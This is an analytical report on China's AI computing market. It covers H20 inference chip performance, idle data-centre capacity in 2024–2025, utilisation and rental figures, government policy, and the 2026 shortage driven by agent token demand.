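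The two groups of chips can be in different cities, because the H20s only send back finished text and occasionally receive an updated model. Gao and colleagues copied a 32-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another in about 30 seconds over a standard network connection. Zhong and colleagues placed the two stages in separate data centres and got up to 1.33 times as much training for the same cost. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that large jobs of this kind increasingly need chips from several clusters, because they can outgrow any single one. So H20s in scattered data centres that could never train a large model together can still help train one, which is a large part of the argument for restricting inference chips.

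How much H20s contribute depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. On mathematics problems, where the model generates long reasoning over few turns, the H20s took 49 to 79 per cent as long as the H800s. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 per cent as long as the H20s. The model has to read what has just happened before each move in the game, so prefill makes up most of the work. Software agents are more like the game, since they may take 30 to 50 turns to fix a piece of code.

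### The H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C

The table uses the same 70-billion-parameter example to compare the H20 with other chips that Chinese companies want or can buy. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, it uses ChinaTalk's figure of 0.77 times the H100's arithmetic speed and Huawei's stated memory speed of 3.2 terabytes per second.

| Chip | Decode step, one user | Users before arithmetic becomes the limit | Reading an 8,000-token prompt |
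|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 17.5 ms | 37 | 3.8 s |
| H100 | 20.9 ms | 295 | 0.6 s |
| H200 | 14.6 ms | 206 | 0.6 s |
| Ascend 910C | 21.9 ms | 240 | 0.7 s |

The H200 is better than the H20 at everything, with the H100's arithmetic speed and 20 per cent more memory speed than the H20. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the point where the H200's arithmetic and memory are in balance at about 206 operations per byte. With 16-bit numbers each user adds one operation per byte, so this agrees with the H200's limit of 206 users. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, report 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for a DeepSeek model, about three times what Ant got from an H20, though under different conditions. A company that can get only a few H200s would do best to keep them for training and long prompts, since their advantage over the H20 in small-batch decode is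 slight.

The 910C is closer to a slower H100 than to an H20. On paper, it would process prompts about five times as fast as an H20 and decode about 20 per cent more slowly. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) says Huawei runs prefill on both the 910C and the older 910B, because prefill depends on arithmetic and little on the connections between chips. DeepSeek's researchers measured the 910C's inference performance at 60 per cent of the H100's. The 910C has 77 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed and 96 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so software or the links between chips must be limiting its performance. If that shortfall applies equally to both phases, the 910C would still process prompts about four times as fast as an H20, but would take nearly twice as long to generate each token of the answer.

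## How much capacity sat idle in 2024 and 2025, and why

In the first half of 2024, China's AI computing centres made 1.7 billion chip-hours available and users took up 560 million of them, according to figures from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, cited by ChinaTalk. Less than a year later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were pressing Nvidia for a million H20s. China had idle chips and a chip shortage at nearly the same time, mostly because the idle chips belonged to other owners, were in different places and were often not the kind the large companies wanted.

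### What the utilisation figures count

"Utilisation" can refer to the share of racks that hold servers, the share of chips that are rented, or the share of arithmetic units that are working at a given moment. One data centre could have servers in 90 per cent of its racks, tenants for 30 per cent of its chips and 10 per cent of its arithmetic units working. Journalists seldom specify which measure they are using.

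TMTPost's figures give a utilisation of about a third and seem to count chips that customers had rented. The 1.7 billion chip-hours equal about 390,000 chips available day and night for the half-year, with 128,000 of them in use. An hour on an old A100 counts the same as an hour on an H100. The figures are probably also incomplete. China had lawfully bought some 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s by then, besides smuggled and Chinese-made chips, so the figures seem to leave out much of the hardware that large companies ran for themselves.

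TMTPost also reported that data centres used less than 60 per cent of their racks. That figure is a poor guide to how busy AI chips were, because it covers the whole industry, including ordinary servers, and a rack full of AI servers counts as used even if nobody has rented them.

The most quoted figure is that up to 80 per cent of China's new computing capacity was unused. MIT Technology Review reported it in March 2025 and attributed it to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure is a maximum, and it does not measure the idle share of all China's AI chips. It covers only new capacity, which is emptier than the total because new centres have had little time to find tenants. But 80 per cent is believable for the worst cases. According to Malay Mail, four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that utilisation was around 20 to 30 per cent, in a report about centres backed by local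 governments.

Another common figure comes from Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put the country's utilisation at 30 per cent. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) quotes this next to a figure of 32 to 36 per cent for OpenAI's training of GPT-4. The OpenAI figure is the share of peak arithmetic speed that its chips achieved while working, not the share of time they were in use. If Wu meant the same thing, Chinese operators were nearly as efficient as OpenAI, and his figure is not evidence of idle data centres.

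Even a company that is short of chips can leave many of them idle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines six months of records from 2025 for an Alibaba cluster of 155,410 chips shared by 81 departments. Before engineers improved the scheduling, the cluster assigned only 68 per cent of its chips to jobs. Some free chips were scattered in ones and twos across servers when a job needed eight together. Others had too few ordinary processors beside them or were too far apart on the network. Departments also reserved chips for busy periods and breakdowns. The engineers raised the share to 93 per cent, partly by lending reserved chips to cheap, interruptible jobs.

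In the same cluster, the median use of the chips' arithmetic units in online inference was 6 per cent. A chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Recommendation systems and other older kinds of model, which accounted for about 70 per cent of the online-inference hours, use even less of the chip. The low figure therefore does not mean that 94 per cent of the chips were surplus.

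| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | First half of 2024 | Chip-hours in use at AI computing centres | ChinaTalk |
| Below 60 per cent | 2024 | Racks in use, all kinds of data centre | ChinaTalk |
| 20 per cent or more | Early 2025 | New computing capacity in use, measure not defined | MIT Technology Review |
| 20 to 30 per cent | Mid-2025 | Estimates by four industry sources | Malay Mail |
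| 68 per cent, later 93 | 2025 | Chips assigned to jobs in one Alibaba cluster | Li and colleagues |
| 6 per cent | 2025 | Median use of arithmetic units in online inference, same cluster | Li and colleagues |

TMTPost's figure of a third and Reuters' figure of 20 to 30 per cent are the most useful for judging a surplus of rentable chips. They come from different people a year apart and roughly agree, although neither is based on a published survey.

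### Rents and payback times

Rental prices also suggest a surplus. MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan.

Such a server cost around $300,000 in China in 2024, or 2.16 million yuan at 7.2 to the dollar. The payback times in the table are that price divided by the rent, adjusted for how much of the time the server was rented out. They exclude electricity, staff, interest and repairs, so the real payback times were longer.

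| Share of time rented out | Payback at 180,000 yuan a month | Payback at 75,000 yuan a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 12 months | 29 months |
| 75 per cent | 16 months | 38 months |
| 70 per cent | 17 months | 41 months |
| 33 per cent | 36 months | 87 months |

Operators said they needed utilisation of 70 to 75 per cent. At that level and the peak rent, they would have recovered the price of the server in about a year and a half, which explains why the business attracted people with no background in computing. At the lower rent it would take more than three years, or more than seven at the utilisation TMTPost reported. By then Nvidia would have released several newer generations of chip. Buyers who paid $48,000 a chip, as in one of the large grey-market deals of 2024, would have needed 28 per cent longer.

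Rents also fell outside China. H100 rents there started at about $4.70 per chip-hour and rose above $8, but by October 2024 they were down to $2, according to the summary in Willison (2024), in *11th October 2024*, of an analysis published by Latent Space, a technology newsletter. The Chinese figures convert to about $4.30 per chip-hour at the peak and $1.80 afterwards. The analysis was written by Eugene Cheah, the founder of an American company that runs AI models for customers. He blamed three things that could happen anywhere: tenants reselling time they had reserved, the use of free existing models, and a decline in the number of companies building new ones.

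China was peculiar in having such low rents under an export ban. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* relays a Financial Times report that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States. ChinaTalk notes that some of these companies may have charged less because their service was poor. Still, if rentable A100s had been scarce in China, they would hardly have rented for 40 per cent less than in the United States.

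### Speculators, officials and scattered chips

The boom in construction began with a bet on training. During the rush of 2023 to build rivals to ChatGPT, anyone with chips to rent could charge a high price. Hong Rui, the president of a Chinese computing company, told Wallstreetcn that people in this phase bought chips first, while the industry was still unsure who would use them. Companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

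Local governments had their own reasons to build data centres. Building one raises a province's investment and output, whether or not it later attracts customers. Beijing had also encouraged construction in the west through its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which was meant to move computing work from the east to places with cheap power. Beijing had not chosen Shaanxi as one of the programme's hubs, but the province built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Che (2024) reports in *Tech war* that Jixi, a coal-mining city near the Russian border, signed a deal for a data centre costing 14 billion yuan.

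State investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' review of procurement documents. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected official bodies and state-owned firms to become the customers, and so built without looking at what the market needed. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, warned in April 2024 that suppliers eager for sales were driving construction. Because a centre takes one to two years to build, planners also had to guess what kind of computing the industry would want by the time it opened, and most of those who started in 2023 guessed wrong.

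Many of the centres were too small for the work their owners had in mind. An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, divides China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips into three types:

- In a "fake" cluster, the company owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. They cannot work on one task.
- In a "pseudo" cluster, all 10,000 chips are in one data centre, but the operator splits them into groups that train different models.
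- In a true cluster, one network joins all the chips, and software can assign every one of them to the same model.

Fake clusters help to explain idle chips, because a customer who wants to train a large model has no use for 500 chips in each of 20 cities. Pseudo clusters explain much less, because an operator who cannot make 10,000 chips work together may still keep them all busy by renting 2,000 to each of five tenants. The labels are also partly a sales pitch, since An Lin's employer competes with the owners of such clusters.

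According to Hong, some early centres had bought the expensive equipment that training requires but had only a few dozen to about 200 servers. How much this limited them depends on the model. A centre with 200 servers, each holding eight H800 chips, could have repeated the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 73 days, which is slow but feasible. With 50 servers, it would have needed 290 days. China Telecom's chief expert on large models described even smaller sites, with perhaps 100 or 200 computing units each.

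Large clusters need skilled staff as well as chips. One industry executive said a failure stops a cluster of 1,000 chips about every 20 days. If failures rise in proportion to size, a cluster of 10,000 would stop about every two days, and each time staff must find the fault and restart the work from the last saved copy. A property developer or city government that has just bought its first AI servers is unlikely to employ people who can do this.

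### Training demand fell before inference demand grew

By 2024 many of the intended customers had stopped training models. TMTPost looked at 188 models that Chinese regulators had approved by October 2024. Only about 10 per cent were still being trained, the developers of nearly half had shifted to building applications on top of models, and more than 30 per cent had made no progress since approval. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost gave no source for these numbers. Sixth Tone cites a Chinese newspaper, the Economic Observer, for a similar share of 144 registered companies, but both outlets may have relied on the same data.

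The reasons were mainly financial. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, put the cost of a single large training run at three to four million dollars and argued that no company should continue once free models were better than its own. According to Caijing, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu also cut back on training temporarily, because their flagship models had come close to OpenAI's GPT-4 and there was no clear successor to catch up with.

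Inference was growing very fast, but from a low base. Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and a trillion a day in August. About 16,000 H20s could generate a trillion tokens a day at the speed Ant Group's engineers later reached with DeepSeek-R1. Baidu would have needed more chips to handle busy hours and because software was less efficient in 2024, but fewer because many of its tokens were prompts, which take less time than answers. Even so, 16,000 is small compared with the roughly 260,000 chips that sat idle at any moment in the first half of 2024, by TMTPost's count.

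Caijing called this a "gap period" between the end of one kind of demand and the arrival of another. Cloud companies and telecoms operators told the magazine that there was enough computing power for the short term but not for the long term. Some engineers expected the gap to close by mid-2025.

Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) described a large excess of capacity in September 2024, before DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. The dates therefore don't support Sixth Tone's explanation that R1 made the new data centres redundant. R1 probably persuaded some more companies to stop training their own models, but it also caused a surge in demand for servers to run it on.

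### Distance, private servers and immature software

Western provinces offered cheap electricity, but the saving is small compared with the rent on an AI server. The Strategist gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for solar power in the west, against up to 0.43 in parts of the east. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so running it all month at the western price instead of the eastern one would save about 1,750 yuan. That is just over 2 per cent of the reduced monthly rent of 75,000 yuan, and less than the rent lost if the server sits idle for one more day.

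In return, operators accepted long distances from their customers. The government wanted network delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but many western sites missed the target, according to a project manager cited by Reuters. Some could not have met it, because light in a glass fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang, so a round trip takes over 30 milliseconds even on a perfectly straight cable.

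The delay caused by distance hardly matters for a chatbot, because an H20 can take several seconds to process a long prompt before it produces any output. It does rule out financial trading and makes it harder to rank videos or advertisements as a page loads. The other drawbacks of remote sites probably did more harm to the AI business. The lines often lacked the bandwidth for large amounts of data, and operators had to pay extra for it. There were also few local customers and engineers. The privately built centre in Guizhou with about 5,600 smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that distance alone doesn't leave a data centre idle. It was fully rented in 2026 because it had the chips that a large internet company wanted.

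Other hardware was idle because only its owner could use it. TMTPost considers 40 to 60 per cent utilisation reasonable for public clouds and 25 to 40 per cent for government clouds, but puts private equipment at no more than 5 per cent. A hospital that runs its own server for an hour a day uses it 4 per cent of the time, and nobody else can rent it for the other 23 hours. The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence about AI chips than it looks, though. Che traces a figure of less than 5 per cent to a State Information Centre report, where it describes the use of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. CPUs often have little to do even when the AI chips next to them are busy. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which have urged the government to move more computing to cloud services, also stand to gain if private equipment looks underused compared with public clouds.

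Software was another problem with Chinese-made chips. Most AI programs were written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to adapt them before they run well on anything else. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so a company wanting to use a foreign model needed Nvidia hardware and could not use government-owned centres. Officials had quietly told many of these centres to prefer Chinese chips. China Mobile filled its new data centre in Harbin with 18,000 of them, and by some accounts Chinese chips made up 85 per cent of the computing equipment it installed in 2024.

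About a fifth of the chips in Alibaba's cluster, or some 31,000, were of a non-Nvidia type that Li and colleagues call XPU-A. XPU-A had better specifications than the H20, but at first it ran generative models at only 80 per cent of the H20's speed, and Alibaba's departments avoided it. After engineers rewrote parts of the software, performance improved by up to 43 per cent, which would make the chip slightly faster than the H20 in the best cases. Requests for it from important jobs then rose 2.5-fold. Better software can reduce this kind of idleness, but in this case writing it took specialists from one of China's largest technology companies.

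### H20s that waited for rare requests

Unlike most of the centres discussed so far, Alibaba Cloud had customers, but it still left many H20s idle for a reason specific to inference. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem and a remedy that Alibaba developed with Peking University.

Alibaba Cloud offers its customers a large catalogue of models. The paper analyses records covering 779 models and about 30,000 chips, in which 94 per cent of the models together received only 1.35 per cent of the requests. Each of these rarely used models still had its own chips, because loading a model takes time and customers expect an answer within seconds. The chips reserved for them made up 17.7 per cent of the total, or about 5,300.

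The obvious remedy is to put several models on one chip, but memory limits this to two or three. Another is to load a model only when a request for it arrives and to remove it when the answer is complete. The paper shows with a short formula why this is not enough:

expected number of busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests each receives per second, and T is how long an answer takes. In Alibaba's case, each model received a request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it, so just over 46 of every 100 models were busy at any moment. If a chip has to finish one model's answer before it can switch to another, 100 models need about 46 chips, even though together they receive fewer than four requests per second.

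Aegaeon, the system the paper presents, switches a chip between models in the middle of an answer. The chip generates part of an answer with one model, moves the conversation's key-value cache to the server's main memory, and loads a second model. It works on a request for that model for a while and later returns to the first. Separate chips handle prefill.

Users don't notice the interruptions because a chip can generate tokens much faster than the service has to deliver them. Alibaba's standard was a first token within 10 seconds and another every 100 milliseconds. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, which an H20 can read in 3.5 milliseconds. So in one second of uninterrupted work, the chip could in principle generate 285 tokens, enough to meet the standard for 28 seconds, and it can spend most of that time on other models.

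This works only if chips switch between models quickly, and at first a switch could take tens of seconds. The engineers cut the delay by up to 97 per cent, to under a second, mainly by keeping the serving program running between models and fetching the next model in advance. In a laboratory test on H800s, ten chips generated answers for up to 70 models, or seven per chip. Under a much stricter speed requirement of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, the system no longer outperformed placing two models on each chip.

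Alibaba then tried Aegaeon in its commercial service on 47 models that had previously occupied 1,192 H20s. Aegaeon served them with 213, 82 per cent fewer, and average utilisation rose to 48 per cent, from between 13 and 34 per cent. The engineers saw no interruptions or missed service commitments in the 70 hours they monitored.

Faster switching accounts for only part of the saving. Of the 47 models, 28 were small enough for one chip and 19 needed four each, so a single copy of every model would fit on 104 chips. Alibaba had reserved more than eleven times that many, so most of the 1,192 must have held spare copies for sudden bursts of traffic and for breakdowns. The 82 per cent reduction also applies only to these models. If Alibaba achieved it for all 5,300 chips that served unpopular models, it would free about 4,350, or 15 per cent of the 30,000. That would help a company that cannot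 buy more chips, but it is far less than an 82 per cent cut in its total need for Nvidia hardware.

### Was it a surplus of inference chips?

Whether China had surplus inference capacity in 2024 depends on whether the term includes training chips, which can also run models. If it does, China had far more capacity than its users' requests could occupy. But little of that hardware was made up of inference chips, because Nvidia had only just begun to sell the H20. The idle Nvidia chips were largely A100s and other types that buyers had wanted for training, and many of the other idle chips were Huawei's.

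Caijing judged that idleness was worst in centres run by state-owned telecoms operators and local governments. These owners accounted for up to 46 per cent of the 242 billion yuan of investment that the magazine counted for 2024. Their true share was lower, because the count leaves out ByteDance and Huawei, which don't publish investment figures. The rest came from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which used their chips mainly in their own businesses.

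The events of 2025 are a better test because demand for inference had arrived by then. Suppose a company wanted only to run models and could rent eight idle H100s for 75,000 yuan a month. In the published tests, an H100 server produced about three times as many tokens as an H20 server. To match the eight H100s, the company would have had to buy 24 H20s for about $288,000, more than two years' rent on the H100s. Renting idle chips should therefore have appealed to anyone who needed capacity for a year or two. Instead, Chinese companies took delivery of some 380,000 H20s in ten weeks and asked for many more.

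Fear of the coming ban explains part of this, because a company that owns its chips still has them when supply stops. Large companies may also have hesitated to rely on smuggled H100s. But the main reason is probably that the idle capacity was a poor substitute. ByteDance and Tencent needed thousands of similar chips in a few well-connected places, while the idle chips were scattered in groups of a few hundred, often of mixed makes.

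The strongest evidence against this reading is that small centres can do inference. The industry ministry's own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote in November 2025 that a centre with hundreds of petaflops of computing power can run models and train small ones. A hundred petaflops is about 100 H100s or 320 A100s. By this standard, many of the idle centres had the right hardware for inference and mainly lacked customers, software and staff. In the same study, the academy found that loads varied widely and singled out centres built by local governments and state investors as the ones that needed to become more useful.

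Stockpiling therefore contributed to the idle capacity, but mostly through speculators who bought chips in 2023 to resell or rent out. On the available evidence, the companies that bought H20s ahead of the 2025 ban did not leave comparable numbers unused. Some H20s did sit idle, as at Alibaba, but the company was keeping them ready for its own customers and soon found a way to use fewer.

### The government's response

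Beijing reacted first by making data centres harder to build. On 23 July 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued a plan for data centres with the industry ministry and two other bodies, according to Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024). The plan is best known for its target of a 60 per cent 上架率, the share of rack space that holds equipment, across the country as a whole by the end of 2025. Servers count towards this target even if nobody rents them. Sixth Tone misread it as meaning that 60 per cent of data centres should be online, and The Strategist that every centre should reach 60 per cent utilisation.

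Under a stronger clause in the plan, a city should in principle not plan any new large data centres if its existing ones have been open for at least a year and have equipment in less than half of their racks. TMTPost reported that the NDRC had also stopped granting new data centres the energy quotas they need, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of the eight official hub regions. Such exceptions worked against the rule's purpose, because Chinese chips were among the hardest to find users for.

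In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would need a signed agreement from a buyer of their computing power and would have to meet a minimum utilisation rate. Some cities had already begun to write similar terms into their contracts, making contractors responsible for finding customers and so giving them much less reason to build in the wrong place. Dezhou, in Shandong province, required the builder of a 200-million-yuan centre to run it for at least five years and to earn a set minimum each year.

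Construction slowed but continued. Local governments and investors cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Yet the state had already put 12.4 billion yuan into computing centres in 2025, about the same pace as in 2024. Most of it went to Xinjiang, one of China's most remote regions.

The government's main idea for existing centres was to pool them. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to link public computing power across the country, with common standards due by 2026 (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). The ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a platform to sell the surplus. Chen Yili, an engineer at the ministry's think tank, said customers would only have to state how much computing and network capacity they needed, without worrying about which chips supplied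 it. Materials from Chen's talk gave 2028 as the date for connecting public computing power nationwide.

Pooling can help with inference and other work that divides into independent pieces, because a request can go to whichever centre is free, but it cannot turn scattered chips into a cluster for training a large model. Chen's promise that customers can ignore the chips is also hard to keep. The centres use a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other hardware, and a model that runs well on one type needs further engineering to run well on another. Alibaba had to do this work for XPU-A even within a single company.

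Officials also tried to lower the price of the idle capacity. Cities gave local companies vouchers to spend on computing, and some local governments asked cloud companies to rent their unused servers. From November 2025, data centres with Chinese chips could get up to half off their electricity bills. The stated purpose of the discount was to compensate operators because Chinese chips use more power, though The Strategist treats it as further evidence of weak demand. Electricity costs only a few per cent of what a server like the H100's can earn in rent, so halving the bill does little to attract customers.

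Some owners sold their chips instead. The chief technology officer of ZStack, a Chinese cloud software company, told Wallstreetcn that dealers in A100s had made money in 2023 but that many chips were still in their boxes a year later. At the height of the boom, an A100 cost nearly 100,000 yuan, or about 800,000 yuan for the eight in a server. By late 2025, a complete A100 server sold for only about a quarter of that, although prices recovered in 2026.

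## How demand in 2026 made advanced chips scarce and left weaker ones idle

The lull between training demand and inference demand that Caijing described in 2024 had ended by early 2026. In April, Chinese AI companies were turning away paying customers because they lacked chips, yet in July the owners of older Huawei servers were still struggling to rent them out. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the shortage of advanced capacity to demand from language models and agents. The weaker capacity stayed underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling and coordination between suppliers and customers.

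### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model. An AI agent is a program that uses the model to work through a task in steps, such as reading a file, changing a line of code and running a test. Each step needs at least one call. The model stores nothing between calls, so the program sends it the whole history of the task every time.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fix a fault in some software. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the test programs produce the rest. The total that the model has to read is:

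tokens read = n × c + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of steps, c is the length of the starting text and a is the number of tokens each step adds. Over 40 steps, the model reads 1.96 million tokens and writes another 20,000. A chatbot question with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer uses 1,500 tokens, so the agent uses about 1,300 times as many. Because the second term grows with the square of n, the model reads 3.6 times as many tokens in an 80-step task as in a 40-step one.

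Operators can avoid most of this work by keeping the key-value cache from one step to the next, so that the chip processes each token only once. The agent's task then takes about 60 times as many tokens as the chatbot's. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, similarly said that agents such as OpenClaw need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

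Agents also change which chips companies want. The H200 has the fast arithmetic needed to read long histories, which the H20 lacks, and the large memory needed to keep many caches, which the H100 lacks.

### China's daily token use

Chinese officials have published national totals for the number of tokens that models process in a day.

| Date | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
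| End of 2025 | About 100 trillion | Calculated from the March 2026 figure |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration and National Bureau of Statistics |
| Undated, published December 2026 | 175 trillion | Financial website, original source not named |

The first and third figures come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026) reports that Mao Shengyong, a deputy director of the statistics bureau, gave the same total for March and said it had risen by more than 40 per cent since the end of 2025, so the two agencies seem to be using the same series. The last figure comes from 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), which describes growth of more than a thousandfold in two years. That fits the official series, but the figure is undated, so it can't show how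 fast use grew after March.

Token counts usually include the history that an agent resends at every step, even when the operator has cached it, so the chips' work has probably grown more slowly than the token totals. The totals also leave out requests that companies refused, so they understate demand during a shortage.

Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* gives another figure, 119.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November 2026, or 17 trillion a day. This figure does not belong in the same series, because it covers only OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, and probably counts the use of Chinese models by customers anywhere in the world.

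China's national total of 140 trillion tokens a day would keep roughly 930,000 H20s running around the clock, assuming that nine-tenths of the tokens were prompts and that the chips processed them at the speeds Ant Group measured with DeepSeek-R1. The total for early 2024 would have needed fewer than 700. Smaller models and caching would reduce the true number, but peaks in demand would raise it. Nvidia was selling China hardly any new chips in the first three months of 2026, but on the same assumptions the increase in tokens over that period alone would have occupied about 270,000 H20s, roughly as many chips as had stood idle at any moment in the first half of 2024.

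### Rationing and higher prices

In April 2026 Caixin reported that the services that let other companies' programs use models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu were overloaded or suspended. In January Zhipu had cut sales of its subscription for programmers to 20 per cent of their earlier level. It raised its prices in February and March, and gave subscribers refunds on 13 April. DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March, but an outage is weaker evidence of a shortage than a refusal to sell, because it can have many causes.

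The largest companies also rationed computing power. During the Spring Festival holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across its departments to free capacity for its models, and ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao chatbot to save chips. In April, Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. Smaller cloud companies were probably worse off. The brokerage Dongwu Securities, cited by Gasgoo, judged that only the top cloud companies could get relatively sufficient high-end capacity.

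Some of this rationing came from how companies charged. A fixed-fee monthly subscription loses money when a customer connects an agent that runs all day, whether or not chips are scarce. In the same month, the American company Anthropic, which has far better access to chips, stopped its Claude Code subscriptions from covering tools like OpenClaw. But underpricing does not explain why Zhipu restricted sales and raised prices at the same time, or why Alibaba suspended internal work.

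Cloud prices rose as well. Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5 to 34 per cent for computing products from 18 April, and Tencent Cloud raised its list prices for AI computing by 5 per cent from 9 May, according to TrendForce. JD Cloud promised to leave the prices of its main products unchanged. Alibaba's increases covered its own Zhenwu 810E chip, so at least one Chinese chip was scarce enough for its owner to charge more for it.

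### Server rents since late 2025

Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that reports metal prices, began publishing daily rents for AI servers in July 2026. The table lists its quotes beside those from other sources, all for renting one eight-chip server for a month.

| Date | Chip | Rent (yuan) | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the 2023 boom | H100 | 180,000 | Not stated | MIT Technology Review |
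| Early 2025 | H100 | 75,000 | Not stated | MIT Technology Review |
| Before the rise that began around October 2025 | H100 | 50,000–60,000, at times 40,000–50,000 | Not stated | TrendForce |
| April 2026 | H100 | 80,000–90,000 | Including rack costs | TrendForce |
| June 2026 | H100 | 65,000 | Beijing region | 中财网 |
| July 2026 | H100 | 80,000 | 32 servers in Inner Mongolia | SMM |
| August 2026 | H100 | 76,000 | One server in Zhejiang, one-year lease | SMM |
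| November 2026 | H100 | 96,000 | Beijing region | 中财网 |
| Before August 2026 | H200 | 120,000–135,000 | Usual range | SMM |
| 6 August 2026 | H200 | 140,000 | In stock | SMM |

The drop from April to June is probably not real, because the April quotes include rack costs and the June one may not. The two figures for the Beijing region, which includes Tianjin and Hebei, are the best measure of the change because they come from the same source and cover the same place. They show a rise of 48 per cent in five months. The November rent was 28 per cent above that of early 2025 and at least 60 per cent above the usual range before the rise, but only about half the 2023 peak.

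SMM's national index was almost the same, at 16.535 yuan per chip-hour on 20 November, or about 96,600 yuan a month for eight chips. The index converts rents for several kinds of chip, including the A100, H20 and Huawei's 910B, into the price of an equivalent H100. SMM (2026) warns that the index is not the transaction price of any one model. 中财网's average price for Chinese tokens, 13.46 yuan per million, is also nearly identical to SMM's token index. Both of the website's figures may therefore come from SMM, so the match only weakly confirms its rental figure.

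Rental prices reflect only a small part of China's computing capacity. Xie Rendong, a deputy general manager at Tencent's cloud business for financial companies, put rental at 5 per cent of total supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. In such a small market, a few large customers can change prices substantially.

In August the H200 rented for 84 per cent more than the H100, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200 has 76 per cent more memory, which long agent tasks need. The gap may also be partly because the H100 offer in SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) was for a single server, which is no use to a customer who needs a cluster.

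Early buyers did very well. TrendForce mentions an H200 server that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025. More than a year later, after running the whole time, it was worth 3 million yuan. Rented continuously at 140,000 yuan a month, it would earn back its purchase price in under 18 months, before running costs. An H100 server at the early-2025 rent would have taken 29 months.

Export controls were only one cause of the rise in Chinese rents. Demand for older Nvidia chips was rising everywhere, and memory and other server parts had also become more expensive. Outside China, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). TrendForce's sources reported a rise of 20 to 30 per cent in China over a similar period. The March rent abroad equals about 93,000 yuan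 a month for eight chips, slightly more than the Chinese quotes for April. The controls mattered more afterwards, because they prevented Chinese companies from responding to high rents by importing newer chips.

### Why idle capacity did not fill the gap

"Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", said Zheng Zheng, a deputy general manager at a Shanghai network company, at SMM's industry summit in November 2026. Zheng described mismatches of three kinds:

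- **Type:** Training needs large clusters, while inference needs small groups of chips.
- **Time:** Capacity is short at busy hours and idle at others, and prices do not vary with the hour.
- **Place:** Regions with cheap power lack customers, and regions with customers lack power.

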